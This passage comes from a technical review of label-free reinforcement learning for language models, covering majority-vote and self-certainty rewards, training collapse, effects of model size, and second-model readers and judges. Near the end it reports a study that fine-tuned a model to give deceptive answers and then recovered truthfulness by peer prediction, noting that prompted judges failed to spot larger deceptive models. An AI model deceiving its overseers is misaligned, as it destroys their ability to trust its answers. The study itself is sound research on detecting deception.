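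Training the 3-billion-parameter model on self-certainty improved its MATH-500 score by five points but cut its GSM8K score from 73.3% to 26.6%. Zhao and colleagues reported 79.2% on GSM8K with the same model and reward. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the GSM8K score rose from 64.9% to 77.8% after 20 steps, then fell to 67.0% after 80. Some of the disagreement could come from stopping training at different times. In the first of these experiments, 3 billion parameters were enough for majority voting but not for self-certainty.

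Model size has a similar effect in a simpler kind of training. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) samples several solutions to each problem from a model, keeps those that agree with the majority answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 1.5 points on MATH-500 but lost 2.3 on GSM8K, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained 9.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.7 on GSM8K.

### Starting with easy problems

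If a weak model fails because wrong answers win its votes, easier problems should help. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on problems of different difficulty levels. The model did best when trained on the easiest two levels and got worse as harder ones were added. When the training set covered levels 1 to 4, its MATH-500 score nearly collapsed.

The paper's remedy, CuMa, sorts the problems into five levels and trains on the easiest first. It also adds synthetic problems of chosen difficulty, written by a language model, and ignores questions without a majority answer, though two matching rollouts are enough to count as a majority. If all eight rollouts disagreed, ordinary voting would have to pick one arbitrarily, and GRPO would give it a large advantage of 2.65. CuMa prevents this, but if only two of the eight agree and their answer is wrong, both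 still get an advantage of 1.73.

CuMa raised the smallest model's score from 23.4% to 32.8% on MATH-500, almost as high as training on correct answers did, and from 26.4% to 32.9% on GSM8K. But the same model's GPQA score fell from 28.8% to 22.7%. In the three larger models, CuMa beat plain majority voting on MATH-500 by at most 0.6 points, and the 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell slightly. So the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong, although CuMa did prevent the smallest model from collapsing. CuMa also requires identifying easy problems, which a model that can't solve them may be unable to do.

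### Can wrong votes cancel out?

The voting threshold treats each question separately, but each update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this lets a model learn even when many of its votes are wrong. They studied five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters before training. For each response, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which rewarding that response would push the model's parameters. This let them calculate two updates from the same responses, one using majority votes and one using correct answers.

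At batch sizes of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch caused the rest. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from majority votes still made a right answer more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

This works because gradients from correct labels partly point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. The errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies the shared part by 16 but the errors by only 4. Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. After they corrected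 for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error in all five models.

Reward errors that share a direction don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues reversed a fifth of the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they chose the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the rewards of the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. Self-certainty scored 0.90, because it favours the same kind of response on every question. This may help explain why it did worse than majority voting for most of the Qwen2.5 models above.

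The argument has a gap for weak models. The comparison leaves out every question on which the 16 rollouts are all right or all wrong, because correct answers then give no gradient to compare with. This removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. A model like Qwen2.5-0.5B would have many more questions that it always gets wrong. On those, the votes contribute only errors, and there are fewer other questions to outweigh those errors.

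Even for a stronger model, agreement between single updates doesn't make the two kinds of training equivalent. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, then took the majority answer from 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem. The majority answer was correct on 74.7% of the problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. Single-sample accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model give its majority answer more often, though it also corrected some wrong ones. Of the 66 problems at the hardest level whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct one after training on votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

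### Larger models can collapse sooner

He and colleagues found an effect of size that seems to contradict the Qwen2.5 results. When they trained models with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra training in mathematics, stayed stable about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that a larger model's greater capacity makes it more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. A larger model may also need fewer updates to learn anything, including how to give consistent answers.

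These results are compatible because final accuracy and time to collapse measure different things. Suppose one model gains 20 points in 100 steps and then collapses, while another gains 5 points and stays stable for 300 steps. The first is more useful if training stops before the collapse, but the second is safer when there is no answer key to show when accuracy starts to fall. Small size can also hurt both measures, as happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

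### Model family and earlier training

Two models of the same size can behave very differently. He et al. compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model built on the same family. With majority voting, more than 80% of the reasoning model's rewards remained correct throughout training. The base model's share was near zero by step 200. Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than five times as large, failed by step 40.

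Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Among the Llama models, the instruct version lasted longest. But by step 180, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with itself on practically every question, as did the base model.

A model can also be stable in one setting and not in another. The reasoning model that stayed stable with majority voting on mathematics eventually got worse when Jin and colleagues trained it on code with each of four certainty rewards. The task and the reward both changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

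Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give more weight to what a model learned in pretraining. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, twice as large but without that training, improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

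This result is worse than the one Zuo and colleagues reported for TTRL, which raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by almost 18 points. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained for a long time on 1,024 separate problems. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so their failures can't be due to problems that were too hard for the model at the start.

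In a related experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is also the label majority voting produces when it fails. Up to 30% wrong labels did little harm in most cases. Qwen models still learned mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. These results are consistent with Zuo and colleagues' success on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where 63% of the initial pseudo-labels were wrong. They fit the idea that correct labels share a direction better than the idea of a fixed voting threshold.

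### Preparing a 3-billion-parameter model

Comparing model families leaves many differences uncontrolled, so Rahman and colleagues also varied the earlier training of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used one version with further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and one without it. They then fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions, before training it with majority voting.

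Majority voting brought no substantial improvement without the reasoning traces, even after the extra pretraining. With the traces, the base model improved modestly and the version with extra pretraining improved most. The ordinary instruct version stayed flat or got worse. All of these models have 3 billion parameters, so this is the best evidence that preparation can matter more than size.

It is less clear what the traces taught the model. Rahman and colleagues point to faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning steps support the answer. They used a language model to judge it. Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen, but many of its right answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them. Training on traces raised the share of right answers that the reasoning supported. The traces also taught the model to write much longer solutions. All the traces ended in correct answers, so the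 preparation used labels even though the later training didn't.

### Starting entropy

Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, that the model must be uncertain enough to begin with. A base model usually has higher token entropy than its instruct version, so a certainty reward has more to change. To test this, they blended the two models by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

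They then trained each blend on self-certainty.

| Share of instruct model ($r$) | Starting entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The result changes between entropies of 0.489 and 0.436, but this apparent threshold may not be due to entropy alone. A model with more of the instruct version blended in also follows formatting instructions better, so it has less to gain from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. Training on self-certainty raised the base model to at most 58.3% on MATH-500, while the instruct version started at 63.6% and fell to 49.6% after 80 steps. The reward gave the base model part of the improvement that the instruct version already had from instruction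 tuning.

He and colleagues object that their base models had higher entropy than their fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. Zhang and colleagues used a different reward and measured early gains rather than stability, so this result doesn't refute their finding. High entropy may show that a model has room to improve quickly, but it doesn't show that the improvement will last.

### Using collapse as a forecast

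He et al. use collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. They train the model with majority voting and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Models that collapse later should gain more. Developers could then use a short run to choose a base model for the expensive training.

They tested this on seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, measuring how much each improved on AIME 2024 after ordinary training. Models that collapsed later tended to improve more. The timing of collapse predicted these gains at least as well as the usual measure, which is the difference between how often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts and how often it solves it in a single attempt. The usual measure doesn't work on multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses inflate it.

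Using one question per update makes the models collapse sooner but keeps their ranking roughly the same. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The seven runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training.

Three of the seven models collapsed by step 22, and the other four lasted at least 112 steps. A correlation across these models could come almost entirely from the difference between the two groups, so it is weak evidence that the measure can rank similar models. The evidence is also limited because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The forecast also implies, oddly, that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B should gain more from ordinary training than Qwen3-4B, because it took longer to collapse.

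As He and colleagues define it, the measure requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't. Someone has to compare the rewards with an answer key to know that fewer than 1% of them are correct. A label-free version would have to rely on a symptom, such as the rollouts agreeing on nearly every question, but a model that had learned the right answers would show the same symptom.

### A theory of weak starts

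Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, try to prove when repeated training on a model's own judgments can overcome a poor start. In their analysis, the reward is the log-probability of the whole response. They describe the starting model by the average inverse probability of its most likely response $y^*$ to each question:

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

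If the most likely response always has probability 0.5, $\kappa_0$ is 2. It can be much larger for long responses. For a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, $\kappa_0$ is about 28,500.

The first result concerns a single round of training on $n$ examples. The round fails on a question if the model's top response still has a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, the share of questions it fails on is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring a factor that depends on the number of possible models. When $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, no method is guaranteed to succeed in one round.

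The second result covers $T$ rounds. It gives an upper limit on failures that is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability of the top response on any question in any round. The second term shrinks exponentially as rounds are added, and the paper concludes that the effect of a weak start disappears.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a weak start still raises the limit through $c$. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $c$ can't be higher than the lowest confidence at the start. Therefore $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least as large as $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, and the first term is never smaller than the second. For example, if the top response starts with probability 0.01 on every question, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is 10 and $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 10. Further rounds remove only the second term, so they can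 at most halve the limit.

Success in this theory also requires only that the model become confident in its own top response. A model that became certain of a wrong answer to every question would count as a complete success, so the theory can't be used to determine how capable a model must be to learn right answers.

### Self-checking and pretraining compute

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated how much a model could gain by training on its own selection of answers, without doing that training. They sampled 128 responses to each question from base models of up to 72 billion parameters, had each model check its own responses, and kept the ones it rated highly. Their estimate, the generation-verification gap, is how much more accurate the kept responses are than the full set.

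On mathematics, the smallest models, Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing with nearly every method of checking. The gap was zero or negative, as it was for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues therefore compared models by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining, which depends on the amount of text as well as the model's size.

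A trend appeared only in the relative gap, which accounts for a model's room to improve by dividing its gain in accuracy by the share of its responses that were wrong. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy gives a relative gap of 0.2, and so does going from 90% to 92%. With some methods of checking, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the undivided gain did not. With those methods, models trained with more compute removed a larger share of their errors but didn't necessarily gain more percentage points.

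The gap also depended on how the model checked its responses. When the model scored them by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", a method much like P(True), the gap was sometimes zero or negative even for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. When it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the gap was positive for all the medium and large models. Most models gained nothing in tasks that mainly require recalling facts, presumably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

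Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of checking and training. The gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capability, and the responses became less varied. Greater capability seems to increase how much a model can gain from its own judgment, but not how long it can keep gaining. This would also explain why larger Qwen2.5 models reached better final scores even though larger models didn't last longer in He and colleagues' experiments.

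### Training above 14 billion parameters

After Zuo and colleagues trained both models with TTRL, Qwen2.5-32B was only 2.7 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and 0.7 points ahead on AIME 2024. The 32B model had started nearly five points behind on MATH-500, so differences in formatting may again account for part of the gains.

Having more than four times as many parameters made little difference to the final scores, as we might expect if the 7-billion-parameter model was already well above any minimum capability this training requires. Because these runs used small test sets, on which training with majority voting tends to stay stable, they can't show whether a 32-billion-parameter model would collapse sooner or later than a smaller one when trained on many thousands of problems.

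## Is a second model's uncertainty a better signal, and how large should that model be?

When a model is confidently wrong, rewarding it for its own certainty reinforces the mistake. A second model can correct this only if it doesn't make the same mistake, so the case for using one depends on how much different models' errors overlap.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Some evidence suggests that different models often don't make the same consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the consistent errors of a Qwen model and a Llama model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when one model's samples all agree, which is where semantic entropy fails, disagreement between models is higher on wrong answers.

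Other evidence points the opposite way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

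Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often a pair of models accepts the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

One study covered 15 models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using classifiers trained on labelled examples to read each model's internal state. With one kind of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept 9.8% of all false claims at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Replacing one of them with a model that accepts only 10% lowers this overlap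 to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation. More accurate models may share more errors, but the correlation would have to rise to about 0.65 to bring the overlap back to 9.8%.

Mixing families had an even smaller measured effect. Shared acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A reader's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than its family.

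### Detecting errors by reading the answer

Gorbett and Jana tested whether a reader's uncertainty reveals errors without any training. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the reader's accuracy exceeded the writer's by more than five percentage points. The models answered TriviaQA's trivia questions with and without a supporting text.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, without | GSM8K |
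|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Reader's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Reader's P(True) | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Reader's own answer agrees | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Writer's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Over all pairs, a second model helped considerably on MMLU, where the writer's own token entropy had an AUROC of 0.595. It helped little on GSM8K, where the writer's entropy scored 0.584, and not at all on TriviaQA without the text, where the writer's entropy scored 0.779.

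MMLU is multiple-choice, so the second model's surprise at an answer mostly depends on whether it would have chosen the same option. That is why surprise does nearly as well there as comparing the two models' answers. On school mathematics, comparing answers works far better. Qwen2.5-7B solves 90% of the GSM8K problems, yet its surprise at the solutions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of only 0.652. Measuring surprise at only the final answer didn't help, perhaps because a wrong number is unsurprising given the faulty reasoning before it. Measuring surprise does take much less compute than comparing answers, because the second model only has to read an answer, not write one.

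A second model's surprise at an answer can be used to detect errors that the answering model's entropy misses. When OLMo-7B was wrong on an MMLU question and Llama-3-8B was right, Llama's surprise was about nine times its average in the other cases, while OLMo's entropy was about the same in all cases. The second model's surprise is a much weaker sign of error when both models are wrong.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU the reader needs different training rather than greater ability, because its surprise worked no better when the accuracy gap between reader and writer was larger (a correlation of 0.12). In their best example, Qwen2.5-7B detected OLMo-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.896. The two models are the same size, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%, so the example is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the equal sizes suggest. On TriviaQA with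 the text, a larger gap did help (a correlation of 0.63). Qwen was only one point more accurate than Mistral-7B there, and its surprise at Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. No reader in these tests was less accurate than the writer.

### Rewarding the answers that a reader expects

Gorbett and Shirazi turned the reader's surprise into a training reward. In its simplest form, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its log-probability under the reader $\pi_\phi$, whose parameters stay fixed. Averaged over responses from the policy $\pi_\theta$, this reward equals

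$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]=-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)-H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the reader. It is large when the policy generates text to which the reader assigns low probability, and zero when the two distributions are identical. Raising the reward therefore pulls the policy's distribution towards the reader's, much as in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

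The second term, the policy's own entropy, also has a minus sign, so it rewards certainty too. Suppose the reader gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that copies these probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, but one that always writes the first response gets −0.69. If training ran long enough with nothing to restrain it, the policy would converge on the response the reader rates most probable, which is sharpening again but based on the reader's probabilities instead of the policy's own.

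The experiments used a token-by-token version, to which the identity applies only loosely. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the reader, and GRPO compares this reward with those of the tokens at the same position in the other seven responses. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the method divides the log-probability of each reader token among the policy tokens it covers, in proportion to their length. For example, if a seven-letter reader token covers policy tokens of two and five letters, they receive two-sevenths and five-sevenths of its log-probability. Gorbett and Shirazi write that a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the drift towards the reader, but in their settings the penalty's weight is zero.

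The paper reports training policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 everyday instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 other prompts, with ties counting as half a win. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. The highest figure is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which won 34.0% of comparisons with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. A trained OLMo model did about as well against a third model as one trained with DPO on human-style preference data. The paper states that it "matches" the DPO model, but it won 44.0% of their direct comparisons, clearly less than half.

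### Eight readers for one policy

Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different readers to find out whether the reader's ability matters. One reader had random parameters, three were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other four came from different families and had 270 million to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the policy's win rates in per cent.

| Reader | Against the base model | Against the instruct version |
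|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| Lowest result with a real reader | 59.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the policy's own base model | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, the largest reader | 70.0 | 34.0 |

Win rates generally rose with the reader's size, but not at every step. The 270-million-parameter Gemma had the lowest win rate of the real readers, and the largest reader only tied for the highest win rate against the base model. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reader did no better than the smaller Qwen readers.

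A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so using the largest reader gained 20 points. Using the policy's own base model as the reader gained 13 points, and using a reader with random parameters gained almost 6. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The largest reader is therefore fairly clearly better than the policy's own base model, but the 3.4-point difference between the random reader and the weakest real reader could be chance.

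It is also unclear what the policy learned from the larger readers. A base model doesn't reliably answer like an assistant, and an instruction-tuned reader assigns higher probability to answers in that style, so much of the improvement could be in style. Some of the paper's sample responses were less accurate after training. Asked for the capital of Australia, one trained model correctly named Canberra, then wrongly added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. Another made up a history for the rock band Starship, where the untrained model had said that it didn't know.

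The paper describes its experiments inconsistently. The usual reader is a 4-billion-parameter Gemma in the main text but a 1-billion-parameter one in an appendix. A table reports that the method beat RENT, the entropy reward described earlier, but the limitations section says no RENT baseline was run. The RENT figures are also hard to reconcile. Untrained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct beats its pretrained version 92.8% of the time and the RENT-trained model beats that version only 67.0% of the time, yet the untrained and RENT-trained models are almost level when compared directly. The table is therefore poor evidence that a separate reader works better than a policy's own certainty.

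### A much larger judge

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. Their company, FuturixAI, built it from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters by adding a trained output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Given a problem and a response, the judge outputs a probability $p$ that the final answer is correct. It does this twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and the method averages the two probabilities.

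A final step calibrates this probability:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a=1.036$ and $b=-0.556$, so a probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. They fitted the reward used in training on 1,024 labelled responses from four other models, although the abstract mentions about a hundred labels. This conversion keeps the judge's ranking but changes the size of the differences between scores. Those sizes affect training because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

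They trained Qwen3-1.7B with several rewards, first on 5,584 competition problems and then on the 1,758 of those that the model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | All problems, 100 steps | Hard problems, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Judge without the trained layer | 75.5 | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 74.1 |
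| Correct answers | 76.9 | 75.3 |

On the full set, the calibrated judge raised accuracy by 4.65 points, about as much as the correct answers did. The random reward added only 0.65 points, so the usual objection to gains on Qwen models, that even random rewards can produce them, is weaker here. The third row uses the original 27-billion-parameter model's ordinary next-token probabilities for the two options, much like P(True), with the same calibration. This simpler signal raised accuracy by 3.35 points, and the 1.3-point difference from the calibrated judge was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using a large reader.

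Unlike the self-certainty rewards, the calibrated judge showed no sign of becoming less reliable as the policy changed. Its average reward differed from the policy's true accuracy by 4 to 6 points throughout the run. However, the run lasted only 100 steps and used a single random seed, and self-certainty can also seem reliable early in training.

On the hard problems, using the judge for the reward scored 1.2 points lower than using the answer key, which is within the margin of error. The judge's probabilities had become too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. The reward here also gave partial credit based on how far a solution got before its first error. Right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much narrower gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. By a rough calculation, partial credit accounts for about half of the 0.41, so overconfidence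 explains only part of the narrow gap.

### Pairing policies and judges

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues kept the policy fixed in *RLLM* and varied the judge more widely. The judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the reward isn't an uncertainty signal, but the experiment shows how a judge's size affects a policy. The policy was an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, and the judges saw no correct answers during the policy's training. The last column shows the policy's average accuracy in five mathematics competitions.

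| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 56.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 41.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 81.1 | 43.4 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judge was better, but size didn't predict the results across families. The 8-billion-parameter Llama helped less than the policy's own model, and the 120-billion-parameter judge did no better than Qwen3-32B. The small judge barely learned from training on 18,774 responses labelled by gpt-oss-120b. The large judge gained 11 points of accuracy from the same procedure, but this raised the policy's score by only 1.5 points.

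Qwen3-1.7B judged 56.6% of answers correctly on a set balanced between correct and incorrect answers, where guessing would give 50%. Training with its verdicts as rewards still improved the policy by 3.6 points. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test random rewards, so some of that improvement may not be due to the verdicts.

### A listener that needs the right answer

A second model can also check whether an explanation supports its conclusion. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes both images and text, to predict which of two images people prefer. A fixed model, the listener, receives the policy's reasoning without its final answer and gives a probability $p$ to the image that people actually chose. The reward is

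$$r=r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\max(0,\;p-0.5)$$

The first term is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, and the second term scores the answer the same way. If the reasoning leads the listener to give the preferred image a probability of 0.9, the last term adds 0.2. Calculating the last term requires knowing which image the human preferred, so this reward needs human labels even though it uses the listener's probability.

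Training with the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4% on images similar to the training data, but from 72% to 76% on images from newer generators. When Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a fixed sentence, the accuracy of the model trained with the listener fell to 70%, while the model trained without it didn't get worse. Training with the listener had evidently made the answers depend more on the reasoning. The listener appears to be a frozen copy of the starting model, so the benefit doesn't require a larger or differently trained listener.

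Disagreement with the listener could also help flag likely errors without labels. Before the listener became part of the reward, the policy's accuracy fell steadily as its image scores diverged from the listener's.

### Can a small reader judge a larger writer?

The experiments on judges suggest using the most capable reader available, but the largest models have no stronger reader. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models as judges of whether a response meets each criterion in a list. One signal was the model's next-token probability for "Yes" against "No". The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state with labels from GPT-4o. The middle columns show agreement with GPT-4o on science questions, measured by macro-F1, for which random guessing scores roughly 0.5. The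 last column shows the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy after training with the probe as its reward, up from 0.232 before training.

| Judge's parameters | Yes/No probability | Probe | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The Yes/No probabilities, which need no labels, were useless for models below 4 billion parameters on this task. The probe worked at every size, so the small models contained information about quality that these probabilities didn't reflect. The best policy was trained using a judge less than half the policy's size. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO little difference to learn from. This result required 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o,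 which also graded the final policy. Xie and colleagues didn't try the Yes/No probabilities as a reward.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found a label-free use for a far smaller reader, SmolLM with 135 million parameters. Their method, peer prediction, measures how much one model's answer $A_s$ helps the reader to predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\log p(A_t\mid A_s)-\log p(A_t)$$

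If the reader assigns the other answer a probability of 0.01 on its own and 0.04 after processing the first, the first answer scores $\log 4$, or 1.39. The reader only has to detect that the two answers fit together, which is easier than determining which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Using a 7-billion-parameter model's written judgments instead of these scores worked less well. In separate tests, prompted judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the difference in size grew, even beyond a hundredfold.

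These results concern deliberate deception, which this method exposes more easily than honest mistakes. Three of the four models that supplied answers for the training were honest copies of the same Llama, so a truthful answer usually had two others to match. If the copies had shared a misconception, the wrong answer would have predicted the others just as well. Training on the same scores also had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't first learned to deceive. A very small reader can evidently help a larger model return to answers it already knew, but this experiment provides no evidence that it can teach the larger model new ones.

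## What does a reader's uncertainty say about the documents it was given?

In many question-answering systems, a search program called a retriever picks passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model called the reader uses them to answer. If helpful passages make the reader more certain, the reader's uncertainty could be used to judge the retriever's choices without anyone having to label passages as relevant or irrelevant. The readers in the studies below have 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and most have between 3 and 9 billion.

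### Feedback from a known answer

The older form of this idea needs labels. As Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata note in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), earlier work trained the retriever and the reader together, which is very expensive with today's large models. A common objective was the probability of the known answer $y^*$ to question $x$, averaged over the retrieved passages $d$:

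$$p(y^*\mid x)=\sum_{d}p(d\mid x)\,p(y^*\mid x,d)$$

The training objective multiplies the retriever's probability for a passage by the reader's probability for the answer after reading that passage. This trains the retriever to favour passages that raise the reader's probability for the known answer.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for models that write their own search queries while they reason. The reward for each search is the average log-probability per token of the known answer given the retrieved documents, minus the same average given random documents from searches on other questions. One example is a question about the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The answer, "Maximilian Wundt", had an average log-probability of −1.82 with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones, so the reward was 1.72.

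This reward can penalise a good search. In one example, the model already knew that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, but the retrieved documents also mentioned 1887, which lowered the log-probability of 1889 from −0.18 to −0.42. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 and reduce those below −0.5 to a tenth of their size. Without this reduction, the model learned to avoid searching.

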